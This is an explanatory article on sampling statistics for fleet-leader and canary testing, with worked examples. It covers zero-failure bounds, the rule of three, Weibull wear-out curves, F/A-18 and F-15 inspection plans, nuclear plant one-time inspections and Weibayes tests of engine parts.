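# How many lead units, and how much lead time, it takes to detect a rare or slow-onset defect

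## How much a small lead group can show

A lead unit, or fleet leader, is a unit that is ahead of others of its type in age or use, and engineers watch it to catch defects before they appear in the rest of the fleet. The fleet means all the units of one type in service, or all the users of one software version or model. Air forces watch the aircraft with the most flying hours, and space agencies keep extra pressure vessels under load on the ground. Software companies send a new version to a small share of users, the canary group, before the rest receive it, and some AI developers release models in the same way. Engineers hope that a defect will appear in the lead units while there is still time to protect the others. The chance of this depends on how many lead units there are, how far ahead they run, and what sort of defect the fleet has.

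If a manufacturer puts five pumps of a new design into service a year before the rest, and all five run for the year without a failure, that is some evidence that the design is sound. But the same result would also be likely if one pump in a hundred had a bad seal, or even one in ten.

### The chance of seeing at least one case

Suppose that a fraction p of all the pumps has the bad seal and that the five lead pumps are a random draw from the fleet. Any one pump is free of the defect with probability 1 − p, so all n lead pumps are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them has it is what remains:

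chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 5, the chance that all five seals are sound is 0.99^5, or 95.1%, so the chance of at least one bad seal is 4.9%.

| Lead units | Defect in 10% of units | Defect in 1% | Defect in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% | 4.9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
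| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

If a fraction p of units have a defect, the chance that a lead group of n units includes at least one of them is about n × p, as long as n × p is small. In that range, doubling the group nearly doubles the chance. As the group grows further, each added unit raises the chance by less. When one unit in a hundred has the defect, a group of a hundred has a 63% chance of including at least one, rather than 100%, because some groups contain two or three bad units and others contain none.

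The formula holds only if each lead unit is as likely to have the defect as any other unit. This is often untrue because lead units tend to be the first ones off the production line. If the supplier changes the seal material after the fortieth pump, the five early pumps cannot have a fault caused by the new material, however long they run. The formula also gives only the chance that at least one lead unit has the defect. The chance of detecting it is lower if the defect might not appear during the trial, or if people might miss it or mistake it for a failure that is equally common in sound units.

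### What a clean record rules out

Once the trial is over, p is still unknown and the result is in hand: n units, no failures. The useful question is then how large p could be before such a clean record became surprising. Write R = 1 − p for the reliability, the probability that a unit gets through the trial, so that n units all get through with probability R^n. Choose a confidence level C, say 95%, and reject every value of R that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The lowest value that survives is

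R = (1 − C)^(1/n)

ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021) uses this formula as the basis of the zero-failure test, which a product passes only if no unit fails. For five pumps at 95% confidence, R is 0.05^(1/5), or 0.55. The year without failures therefore rules out, at that confidence, only a defect that strikes more than 45% of pumps within a year. At 90% confidence, the figure is still 37%.

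Claiming reliability R at confidence C requires n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) units, rounded up, with no failures. ASTM's table gives 299 units for 99% reliability at 95% confidence. A claim of 95% reliability at the same confidence takes 59 units, and 90% reliability at 90% confidence takes 22. One failure among those 22 lowers the demonstrated reliability from 90% to 83.4% at the same confidence. Allowing one failure while still claiming 99% reliability at 95% confidence raises the requirement from 299 units to 473.

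After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, and it comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the upper bound p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. The rule became widely known through a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", though Louis had published on the same problem in 1981. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for more than 30 observations. At 20 it gives 15%, where the exact answer is 14%. At five it is too inaccurate to use, giving 60% where the exact answer is 45%.

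Eypasch and colleagues, surgeons in Cologne, were responding to other surgeons' reports of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. They applied the rule to published series of gallbladder and appendix removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The highest rate compatible with these clean records ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series. The higher limits came from series with fewer patients and don't imply that the operation was more dangerous in those hospitals.

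A second medical example is closer to the situation of an engineer with a new design. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) takes it from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established contrast agent, the fluid injected to make tissue visible on a scan, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's rate. Showing at 95% confidence that the new agent is no worse than the old would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

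Using the 1.8% upper limit as an estimate of the risk is a mistake. Winkler and colleagues argue that decision makers should take the Bayesian approach, which starts from what they already know and updates it with the data. They suppose that the new agent is expected to be about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its rate is below five times the old rate. After 167 patients with no failures, the best estimate of the risk falls to 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%. Because the data contain no failures, these figures depend on the starting assumption. When they tried several supposedly neutral assumptions, meant to add no prior knowledge, the 95% limit ranged from almost zero to 1.8%.

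Their interest came from a case in which a cautious bound was misleading. The newborn daughter of one of the three was the first to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the rule-of-three ceiling is used as the false-positive rate, the probability that she had the disorder is below 2%, but with their best estimate of that rate it is 5.3%. Using a ceiling on the false-alarm rate makes an alarm look less serious than it is, and an engineer weighing the first failure in a lead group could make the same error.

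Adding several rule-of-three bounds also gives an overly pessimistic total, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. An engineer might list ten failure modes, or ways the pump can fail, bound the rate of each at 3/n and add them to get 30/n. But no pump failed in any of the ten ways, so the rate of all ten together is below 3/n.

### Power and confidence

Power is the chance that a lead group reveals a defect of a stated rate if the defect is present. It depends only on the size of the group and that rate, so the planner can calculate it before any unit runs. The table above shows power. A confidence level applies to a bound stated after the trial, and it describes how often the method used to calculate that bound gives a correct one.

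Power and confidence are easy to confuse because both come from the expression (1 − p)^n. A group of 299 units has 95% power against a defect in 1% of the fleet, and if the group runs clean, the engineer can say at 95% confidence that the defect affects less than 1%. Power equals the confidence level only at that 1% rate. The same group has 78% power against a defect in 0.5% of units and 26% against one in 0.1%. So a trial of 299 units would miss a one-in-a-thousand defect about three times in four, even though its 95% confidence claim is correct. In a fleet of 100,000, that defect would affect about a hundred units. With 167 patients, the radiologists had a 92% chance of seeing at least one reaction if the new agent was ten times as risky as the old one, but only a 22% chance if it was exactly as risky.

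The chance that the fleet is sound depends on how likely a defect was to begin with, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance that the fleet is sound. Suppose that one in five new pump designs has a fault in 1% of its units, and the rest have none. If five pumps of a new design show no fault, the probability that the design has the fault falls only from 20% to 19.2%. If 300 pumps show no fault, it falls to 1.2%.

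Reliability engineers run into the reverse problem when they use a large zero-failure test to approve a product. A group of five passes most bad designs, but the large test rejects many acceptable ones. In an ASTM example, showing that the mean time to failure is at least 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure. A product that meets the requirement exactly will pass only 5% of the time. *Building on Reliability* (Luko and Neubauer, 2021) gives the general result that a product that only just meets the requirement passes with probability 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. To have an even chance of passing the ASTM test, a product needs a true mean of about 4,330 hours, more than four times the requirement.

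### Three kinds of defect

The pump with the bad seal represents a defect present in only some units. Abernethy (2023), in *An Overview of Weibull Analysis*, calls these "batch" problems, in which a failure mode affects only a subset of the fleet, such as the units from one week's production. A lead group can reveal such a defect only if it contains an affected unit. Running five sound pumps for ten years won't reveal a fault in some other pump. More lead units help, and so does drawing them from different production dates and suppliers.

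Other failures occur at random, at a steady rate per hour of use, in units that are all alike. Lightning, voltage spikes and stones thrown up into a fan cause failures of this kind. The chance of seeing one depends on the group's total exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, and not on how that use is divided among the units. If the failure rate is λ per hour and the group accumulates T hours in total, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − exp(−λT), and the rule of three becomes 3/T. To show at 95% confidence that a part fails no more than 2.5 times in 100,000 cycles, ASTM calculates that the group needs a total of about 119,800 cycles without a failure, which ten units could supply by running 11,983 cycles each.

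Being older gives lead units no advantage in detecting failures that occur at a constant rate, because an old unit is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Suppose a failure occurs on average once in 10,000 pump-hours. If five lead pumps have each run 1,000 hours, the chance that at least one of them has failed is 39%. If customers then run 500 pumps for 100 hours each, that is ten times as many hours in total, and the chance of at least one failure is over 99%.

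If a design fault means that every unit will eventually fail from wear, it doesn't matter which units the manufacturer picks. Even one may reveal the fault if it runs long enough, but adding more units may not help if they all stop too early, even if there are a hundred of them.

### The Weibull curve

Engineers describe how failures depend on age with a curve that carries the name of the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull. He devised it in 1937 and presented it to American readers in 1951, claiming only that it "may sometimes render good service". Abernethy, who later developed the method at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, recalls that most of its first readers were sceptical and that he was among them. The curve gives the fraction of units that have failed by age t:

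F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/η)^β)

The number η (eta) is the characteristic life. When t equals η, the fraction is 1 − 1/e whatever the value of β, so η is the age by which 63.2% of the units have failed. The number β (beta) is the shape, and it governs the hazard rate, the rate at which units that have survived so far fail at a given age:

h(t) = (β/η) × (t/η)^(β − 1)

If β is below 1, the hazard rate falls with age. Luko and Neubauer link this to early failures, or "infant mortality", which typically follow a product launch or a modification. If β equals 1, the hazard rate is constant, as with random failures. If β is above 1, the hazard rate rises, as with wear and fatigue. The table below covers three failure modes, each with a characteristic life of 10,000 hours. Each cell gives the share of units that have failed, followed by the hazard rate per 1,000 hours.

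| Age | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 27%; 0.16 | 9.5%; 0.10 | 0.1%; 0.003 |
| 5,000 hours | 51%; 0.07 | 39%; 0.10 | 12%; 0.075 |
| 10,000 hours | 63%; 0.05 | 63%; 0.10 | 63%; 0.30 |

At 1,000 hours, the wear-out mode with β = 3 has caused almost no failures, though by 10,000 hours it will have caused nearly two in three units to fail. The effect on a lead group can be seen by keeping total exposure at 10,000 hours and changing only the number of units that share it. The chance that at least one of n units fails by age t is 1 − exp(−n(t/η)^β).

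| How the group shares 10,000 hours | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit for 10,000 hours | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 5 units for 2,000 hours each | 89% | 63% | 3.9% |
| 50 units for 200 hours each | 99.9% | 63% | 0.04% |

To catch early failures, it is better to run many units briefly. A low β is often the sign of a batch problem; ASTM describes infant mortality as a severe condition in some units that makes them fail early, while the others may last many times longer. For wear-out, spreading 10,000 hours over fifty units makes the test nearly useless, because each unit runs for only 200 hours. Running one unit continuously for all 10,000 hours takes almost fourteen months, though, compared with eight days for the fifty units. Formal test plans use β in this way to trade units against hours.

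The formula also gives the lead that a small group needs. A group of n lead units and a group of N younger units are equally likely to have had a first failure when the lead units are (N/n)^(1/β) times as old as the others. The characteristic life cancels out, so an engineer can use the ratio without knowing when the part will wear out. For five lead units and 500 others, N/n is 100. The lead units then have to be 4.6 times as old as the rest if β = 3, and 100 times as old if β = 1, which is the equal-exposure rule for random failures. ASTM reports that β usually lies between 1.5 and 2 for spalling, the flaking of a bearing's surface, and between 4.5 and 6 for high-cycle fatigue in aerospace parts. With the same group sizes, the ratio is between 10 and 22 for the bearings and between 2.2 and 2.8 for the fatigue cracks. With a shorter lead, the first failure is more likely to happen to a customer.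 A manufacturer that also needs time to find the cause and replace the parts must start with a longer lead than these break-even ratios give.

Some failure modes also have a minimum age. Abernethy explains that a bearing with an unbalanced roller cannot fail at once, because the roller must wobble through many rotations before it destroys the cage that holds it. The curve therefore starts at an age later than zero. Lead units that have not reached that age provide no evidence about the failure, however many there are.

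Any estimate of β should refer to one failure mode. Abernethy warns that if an engineer plots all the failures of a diesel engine together, β comes out close to 1, so the failures look random and the plot hides both early failures and wear-out. Age should also be measured in a unit that suits the failure mode. Fatigue depends on load cycles, starter motor wear on the number of starts, and the aging of some turbine parts on time at high temperature. A lead pump that has run 10,000 hours without stopping is far ahead of the fleet in hours, but it has fewer starts than a customer's pump that switches on every morning.

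## Navy F/A-18s: how many of the most-used aircraft to inspect

In the early 1980s the US Navy was introducing a new fighter, the F/A-18. Its older fighters went to a depot every few years, where workers took each aircraft apart, inspected it and reassembled it. The Navy hoped to drop this routine for the F/A-18. Under its Age Exploration Program, it would inspect only a sample of the most-used aircraft each year for flaws at selected points in the structure.

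Rose (1984), in *The Development of Scheduled Maintenance Programs for Naval Aircraft*, estimated that inspecting 28 F/A-18s a year from a planned fleet of 1,300 would cost about $9 million. Rose put the cost of regular depot visits for a smaller fleet of 440 F-14s, an older Navy fighter, at about $122 million a year.

By 1986 these inspections usually found nothing wrong. In *Statistical Aspects of the F/A-18 AGE Exploration Program*, a Naval Postgraduate School report, Lindsay (1986) worked out how much the Navy could conclude from that.

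### The case for 22 aircraft

The calculation starts with one inspection site, such as the fitting that attaches the moving tail surface. Reliability at that site is the share of aircraft with no flaw there. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure bound from the previous section gives a reliability of at least 0.741 after ten clean aircraft, 0.905 after 30 and 0.970 after 100. Up to 26% of aircraft could therefore still have a flaw at that site after ten clean aircraft, and up to 9.5% after 30. After 25 clean aircraft the bound is 0.887, so up to 11.3% could have a flaw, which Lindsay's text misprints as 13.3%.

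McDonnell Aircraft Company, which built the F/A-18, had proposed a sample of 22 in 1983 to have a 90% chance (1 − 0.9^22) of including at least one flawed aircraft if 10% of aircraft had the flaw. The Navy planned to start with 28, which raises the chance to 95%. Rose calls these figures confidence levels, but they are statistical power. If all 22 aircraft turn out clean, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of aircraft with the flaw is 12.7%, above the 10% in the plan.

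The 10% threshold was also a choice, and in a fleet of 1,300 it means 130 flawed aircraft. If 2% of the fleet (26 aircraft) had the flaw, a sample of 22 would include at least one of them only 36% of the time. If 5% had it, a sample of 45 would be needed for a 90% chance of including one.

McDonnell meant the 22 aircraft to cover the first 450 built. For the next two groups of 450, it proposed a Bayesian method to combine new inspections with a prior estimate of reliability. Lindsay points out that the company's report doesn't give the prior or explain how to combine it with the data. These omissions are serious when the inspections find nothing, because the answer then depends heavily on the prior, as it did for the contrast agent.

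### Flaws that inspectors miss

All of these figures are based on the assumption that an inspector always finds the flaw in a flawed aircraft. Rose cites a large Air Force study in which the chance of finding a crack shorter than half an inch was as low as 50%.

Let p_d be the detection probability, the chance that an inspection reveals a flaw that is there. An aircraft can pass inspection in two ways. It may have no flaw, which has probability R, or it may have a flaw that the inspector misses, which has probability (1 − R)(1 − p_d). Adding the two gives

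chance that one aircraft passes = 1 − p_d(1 − R)

The chance that n aircraft all pass is this expression to the power n. To find the lowest reliability that a clean sample allows, set it equal to 0.05 and solve for R:

lower bound on R = 1 − (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / p_d

For 30 aircraft, 0.05^(1/30) is 0.905, so the term in brackets is 0.095. Dividing by a p_d of 0.8 gives 0.119. The bound falls from 0.905 to 0.88, so up to 12% of aircraft may have the flaw, instead of 9.5%.

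| Clean aircraft | Bound if inspectors find every flaw | Bound if they find 80% | Bound if they find 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 22 | 0.873 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.905 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

As a rough guide, n inspections with detection probability p_d are equivalent to n × p_d perfect ones, so 30 inspections at 0.8 are equivalent to about 24. Imperfect detection also lowers power. If inspectors find half of the flaws, inspecting McDonnell's 22 aircraft has a 68% chance of finding a flaw present in 10% of aircraft, and getting back to 90% takes 45 aircraft. At Rose's assumed cost per aircraft, 45 inspections would cost about $14.6 million a year, still far less than regular depot visits.

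The correction changes only the bound. The simple estimate of reliability, the share of inspected aircraft without a flaw, is 1.0 for any clean sample, whatever value of p_d the engineer uses, so a report that gives only this estimate does not show the effect of poor inspection.

Engineers often leave out p_d because they find it hard to estimate. Lindsay argues that this amounts to assuming p_d = 1, and that anyone who believes inspectors make mistakes should be able to make a better guess. None of the three earlier sampling plans he reviewed, from McDonnell, the Air Force and the Navy's own engineers, allowed for missed flaws.

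Inspectors can also report a flaw that isn't there. When most aircraft are sound, these false alarms distort the results more than misses do. In a fleet where 95% of aircraft are sound, a full inspection that misses one flaw in ten and raises no false alarms will on average show 95.5% as sound. One that finds every flaw but wrongly reports flaws in 10% of the sound aircraft will show 85.5%. The Navy program could treat false alarms as negligible because inspectors confirmed each reported flaw with a different method.

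The formula for p_d assumes that misses are independent, which is the weakest part of the correction. Suppose 10% of aircraft have a flaw and p_d is 0.5. If inspectors overlook half of the cracks at random, a sample of 100 aircraft will almost certainly reveal the flaw. But if p_d is 0.5 because there is an even chance that the method cannot show this type of crack at all, perhaps because a fitting covers it, the chance of finding the flaw is only 50%, whether the sample is 100 aircraft or 1,000. Improving that chance would require a different inspection method.

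### When the fleet is small

The bound also treats the fleet as if it had no end, so that finding one sound aircraft tells the inspector nothing about how many flawed ones remain. In a real fleet, each sound aircraft that the inspector sets aside makes the flawed ones a larger share of the rest. If N aircraft include D flawed ones, the chance that n inspected aircraft are all sound is

(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … , with n factors in all

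This is the hypergeometric distribution. The simpler formula, (1 − D/N)^n, uses the first factor for every aircraft inspected, so it overstates the chance of finding no defects and gives a bound that is too cautious.

The simple and exact formulas usually give similar results. For 30 clean aircraft out of 300, the simple formula gives 0.9050 and the exact one gives 0.9096, a difference of one or two aircraft. Lindsay uses the common rule that the correction is unnecessary if the sample is less than 10% of the fleet, so the Navy could ignore it when inspecting 22 aircraft out of 450.

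With a fleet of 20, though, it matters a lot. If inspectors check 13 of the 20 and find no flaws, the simple formula gives an upper limit of four flawed aircraft at 95% confidence. The exact calculation gives a limit of two, because if three were flawed, a sample of 13 would miss all of them only 3% of the time. If a perfect inspection of all 20 finds no flaws, then no aircraft has the flaw, but the simple formula would still give a limit of two.

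In small fleets, an exact 95% bound is also usually impossible, because the number of flawed aircraft must be a whole number. If an engineer inspects 13 aircraft in a fleet of 20 and finds no flaw, they can claim with 89% confidence that at most one aircraft has the flaw, or with 97% confidence that at most two do, but there is no bound in between.

### Which aircraft a clean sample describes

To use the small-fleet correction, an engineer must decide which aircraft make up the fleet. The Navy picked its sample by measures of wear, such as the number of arrested landings, in which a cable on the carrier deck stops the aircraft, or an index of fatigue at the wing root, where the wing joins the body. These aircraft are more worn than the others, so they aren't a random sample of the fleet on the day of the inspection. Lindsay concludes that the result applies to F/A-18s in general only when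 they reach the same level of wear. If the inspected aircraft had fatigue indexes between two values, the bound applies to other F/A-18s when their indexes are in that range. The aircraft are never all in that range at the same time, and in 1986 some had not yet been built.

For flaws that come with wear, the same bound is more cautious than it needs to be for the current fleet. Suppose the flaw follows a Weibull curve with β = 3, and finding no flaw in 30 leaders puts its rate at their age below 9.5%. The limit for aircraft half as old is then 1.2%. But the limit for the leaders rises quickly as they continue to fly, reaching 18% when they are 26% older and 55% when they are twice as old. This is a good reason to inspect a new sample each year.

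The claim about later aircraft depends on the assumption that they will be like the leaders at the same level of wear. Lindsay states this assumption and notes that researchers in agriculture and medicine often do the same, but he doesn't test it, and it could fail in several ways.

Changes during production are the most obvious reason a sample of the most-used aircraft could miss a flaw. The Navy's F-4 fighter entered service in 1961, and its designers reworked later models in the mid-1960s to remove some of the more troublesome features. If the makers of the F/A-18 changed a fitting halfway through production, and the new fitting cracked in one out of five aircraft that had it, 10% of all the aircraft would eventually have the flaw. McDonnell's sample of 22 lead aircraft is meant to catch a flaw that common 90% of the time, but it would have no chance of catching this one if all 22 came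 from the first half of production.

The leaders may also be ahead in one kind of wear and behind in another. If one aircraft makes 1,000 arrested landings in four years and another takes ten years, their landing gear may have similar fatigue, but the second aircraft has spent two and a half times as long in salt air. Finding no corrosion on the first aircraft at 1,000 landings is weak evidence about the second, so one list of leaders is not enough. Rose expected the Navy to draw several overlapping samples, including one for flight hours, one for catapult launches and one for service on carriers with decks close to the water.

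Another possibility is that the most-used aircraft are the best ones. Squadrons fly the aircraft that are ready to fly, so an aircraft that often breaks down builds up hours slowly. If the same poor workmanship causes both the breakdowns and the cracks, the most-used aircraft will have fewer cracks than the others will have when they reach the same age. Neither Lindsay nor Rose gives data showing whether this happened.

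The F/A-18 had built-in strain gauges, which measured the loads on each airframe more accurately than the instruments on earlier fighters. This makes it easier to match a later aircraft to a leader with the same fatigue, but it doesn't account for production changes or corrosion. The direct test would be to inspect some of the later aircraft when they reach the wear at which the leaders showed no flaws. Many would be at a depot anyway for modifications or repairs, which would reduce the cost. But if 10% of the later aircraft had a flaw, inspecting five would have only a 41% chance of finding it, so a serious test needs about as many aircraft as the original sample.

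### The Air Force rule for the F-15

The Air Force also used a two-stage rule to inspect a sample of its F-15 fighters. Inspectors first looked at 11 aircraft. If they found no flaws, the Air Force did nothing further, and if they found two or more, it took corrective action for the fleet. If they found exactly one, they inspected 13 more aircraft, and any flaw among those led to corrective action.

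The rule leads to no action in two cases: when the first 11 aircraft are clean, or when exactly one of them has a flaw and the next 13 are clean. If a fraction p of aircraft have the flaw, then

chance of action = 1 − (1 − p)^11 − 11p(1 − p)^23

At p = 5%, the first 11 aircraft are all clean 57% of the time, and 17% of the time one of them is flawed and the next 13 are clean. The rule leads to action the remaining 26% of the time. The table compares the rule's chance of leading to action with the chance that a single sample of 22 reveals at least one flaw. The columns for 70% detection use the detection rate that Lindsay assumed for both programs.

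| Share of aircraft with the flaw | F-15 rule, perfect inspection | F-15 rule, 70% detection | 22 aircraft, perfect inspection | 22 aircraft, 70% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1% | 20% | 14% |
| 5% | 26% | 15% | 68% | 54% |
| 10% | 59% | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 90% | 76% | 99% | 96% |

The Air Force designed the rule to detect a flaw in 20% of aircraft with 90% probability, and the table shows that it does if inspectors miss nothing. If 10% of aircraft have the flaw, the Air Force fails to act about four times in ten. In roughly a quarter of those failures, inspectors find a flaw in the first 11 aircraft, but the Air Force takes no action for the fleet because the next 13 are clean. Yet one flaw in 24 aircraft, treated as a single sample, is consistent at 95% confidence with a flaw in up to 18% of the fleet.

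The rule reduces the average number of inspections from 22 to 16 at a 10% flaw rate, and to about 12 at 1%. It also prevents the Air Force from treating one odd aircraft as a fleet-wide problem. The rule is less useful for estimating reliability because the sample size changes from year to year. Finding no flaws in 11 aircraft, with a 70% chance of detecting a flaw in each, supports a reliability of only 0.66.

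Air Force staff told Rose that the detailed basis for these numbers was no longer available. The regulation describes the sample as not statistically valid but "the most practical sampling of the worst case aircraft". Inspecting 11 heavily used aircraft can give early warning of a common problem, but a clean result is weak evidence that the fleet has no rarer ones.

### One-time inspections in nuclear plants

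US nuclear plants use a similar sample size for parts that nobody expects to be ageing badly. An operator that wants to run a reactor beyond 60 years must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it can manage ageing in pipes, tanks and other components. Where a program such as water chemistry control should already prevent damage, the NRC's guidance recommends a one-time inspection to confirm that it does. The 2017 text, which the Electric Power Research Institute reproduces in EPRI's *XI.M32 (NUREG-2191 R0)*, sets the sample at 20% of the components that share the same material, environment and type of ageing, up to 25 at each reactor. The cap of 25 was already in the earlier guidance, which appears in EPRI's *XI.M32 (NUREG-1801 R2)*. The NRC published a revised edition, the *Generic Aging Lessons Learned for Subsequent License Renewal (GALL-SLR) Report*, in 2025.

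Using the exact calculation for small fleets, and assuming that inspectors miss nothing, these samples leave the following room for flaws at 95% confidence.

| Components in the group | Inspected | Most that could still have the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 7 (70%) |
| 50 | 10 | 11 (22%) |
| 125 | 25 | 12 (9.6%) |
| 1,000 | 25 | 111 (11%) |

For large groups, the cap gives about the same assurance as the Navy's samples of 22 to 28 aircraft. The 20% rule is much weaker for small groups, because the number of components inspected matters far more than the percentage. Inspecting two components out of ten can rule out only a flaw that affects nearly all of them, though it covers the same percentage as inspecting 25 out of 125.

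Besides setting a sample size, the guidance tells operators to focus, where practical, on the "bounding or lead components", those most likely to age because of long service or harsh conditions. If these really are the worst, a clean result is stronger evidence about the other components than the table suggests. However, the components in one plant have often been in service for about the same time, so unlike the Navy's lead aircraft, the lead components may be ahead only in the harshness of their conditions. The guidance therefore also requires the inspections to take place within the last ten years before the extended period begins, and late enough for slow forms of ageing to show. Where operators already know that a type of ageing is taking place, they must inspect the affected parts periodically rather than once.

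The response to a failed inspection is also stricter than under the F-15 rule. Unless the operator corrects the cause for every component in the group, each failure requires inspecting at least five more components, or 20% of the group if that is fewer. If a flaw affects 10% of the group, five more inspections have only a 41% chance of finding another case, compared with 75% for the Air Force's 13. But even if all five pass, one component that fails the acceptance criteria is enough to require periodic inspections of the whole group.

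## Engine parts: how long a few units must run without failing

An inspection of the most-used aircraft, or of the lead components in a power plant, covers only the age those units have reached, but an engineer who tests a new part on a stand can choose the age. At Pratt & Whitney, the difficulty was usually the number of parts. The engineers might have three or ten redesigned parts to run before the new version went into a fleet of more than a thousand engines. If three parts all survive the required life, that shows a reliability of only 0.46 at 90% confidence. The engineers learned more from the same three parts by running them well past the required life and using what they already knew about how that kind of part wears out.

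Abernethy recalls that Dorian Shainin, who introduced him to statistical engineering in the mid-1950s, pressed the company to use Weibull's curve and wrote the first booklet on it. Abernethy and others at the company then adapted it to very small samples. They showed their methods to the Air Force, the Navy and several suppliers, but published nothing for years. Abernethy, Breneman and colleagues then wrote up the methods for the Air Force in the *Weibull Analysis Handbook* (1983).

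### Trading units for running time

The methods use the Weibull curve from the first section, with shape β and characteristic life η. Suppose a part must reach a life y with reliability R, and the test runs each unit for m times that life. A unit survives to age y with probability exp(−(y/η)^β), which is R. It survives to age my with probability exp(−(my/η)^β), which equals R^(m^β) because the exponent is m^β times as large. One unit that survives m lives therefore gives as much evidence as m^β units that each survive one life.

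All n units survive with probability R^(n × m^β). Setting this equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence level, and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / (m^β × ln R)

When m is 1, β drops out and the formula is the ordinary one for a zero-failure test.

Luko and Neubauer give the example of a test to show, with 90% confidence, that a part has 90% reliability at 1,000 cycles. If each unit runs for 1,000 cycles, ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 = 21.85, so 22 units must run without failing. If β is 2, a modest rate of wear-out, and each unit runs for 2,000 cycles, then m^β is 2^2 = 4. Dividing 21.85 by 4 gives 5.46, so the test needs 6 units, and the total running time falls from 22,000 cycles to 12,000.

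A fuller example in the 1983 handbook concerns a combustor, the chamber in which a jet engine burns its fuel. The goal was 99% reliability at 1,800 cycles. A combustor failed if it had a crack around its circumference longer than 20 inches, out of a possible 53. The engineers knew from experience that the time to a crack of that length followed a Weibull curve with β = 3. They had ten combustors and wanted 90% confidence that the design met the goal.

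Abernethy and colleagues turn the goal into a characteristic life, η. If 99% of combustors survive 1,800 cycles and β is 3, then η is 1,800 / (−ln 0.99)^(1/3), or 8,341 cycles. The test has to show that η is at least 8,341. The probability that ten combustors with exactly that η all survive to age t is exp(−10 × (t/8,341)^3), which is 10% when t is 0.613 × 8,341, or 5,113 cycles. The design passes if ten combustors run for 5,113 cycles each and none develops a 20-inch crack. The formula above gives the same plan. Each combustor runs for 2.84 required lives, and 2.84^3 is 22.9, so the test needs 229 / 22.9, or ten, combustors instead of the 229 needed for a test of one life.

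The engineers then supposed that each combustor could run for only 750 cycles. They would have needed 3,159 combustors (3,168 without the rounding in their table). Together these would run for about 2.4 million cycles, 46 times the total for the ten combustors.

### Lead units short of the required life

Lead units in service are usually like the 750-cycle combustors. The most-used engine in a fleet has seldom passed the life engineers want to prove, so m is below 1 and each lead unit counts as less than one unit. In Luko and Neubauer's example, if β is 3 and the lead units have reached 500 cycles, half the required life, each counts as 0.5^3, or an eighth of a unit, and the number needed rises from 22 to 175. If only six lead units have reached 500 cycles without a failure, the reliability they demonstrate at 1,000 cycles is only 0.05.

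The table gives the number of units needed to show 90% reliability at 90% confidence, with no failures.

| How far each unit runs | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the required life | 44 | 88 | 175 | 700 |
| 80% of it | 28 | 35 | 43 | 67 |
| All of it | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Twice the required life | 11 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

When the wear-out curve is steep, running units to half the required life without a failure is very weak evidence that they will last the full life, but in theory a single unit that survives twice the required life is enough. The Takata airbag case calls for a separate calculation of how far ahead the lead units must be when the rest of the fleet is already in service.

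### Weibayes: fixing β from experience

A planner needs a value for β before the test starts. β cannot be estimated from a test with no failures, and an estimate from only a few failures is poor. Abernethy and colleagues simulated a fleet of 2,000 units with a failure mode whose true β was 3, estimated β after the fifth failure, and repeated this 1,000 times. Half of the estimates were above 3.5, including 314 above 4.5, and 294 were below 2.5.

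Their method for such cases is Weibayes. The engineer fixes β from earlier failures of the same kind, or from the physics of the failure, and uses the new data only to estimate η:

η = (Σ tᵢ^β / r)^(1/β)

Here tᵢ is the running time of each unit, whether or not it failed, and r is the number of failures. Raising a Weibull lifetime to the power β turns it into a lifetime with a constant failure rate, so the engineer can add up the transformed times as one adds up hours of exposure for random failures.

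If nothing has failed, r is zero and the formula would divide by zero. The engineer then sets r to 1, as if the first failure were about to happen, which gives a lower bound on η at 63% confidence. For 90% confidence the divisor is 2.30 instead of 1, and for 95% it is 3.00, which is the 3 in the rule of three. Weibayes uses a single assumed value of β, despite its Bayesian-sounding name, whereas Winkler and colleagues spread their prior belief about a risk over a range of values.

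According to Abernethy, others invented the method independently. Wayne Nelson's 1985 paper in the *Journal of Quality Technology*, "Weibull Analysis of Reliability Data with Few or No Failures", also assumes β and gives confidence limits for tests in which some units fail. At 90% confidence, the divisor is 2.30 with no failures, 3.89 with one and 5.32 with two.

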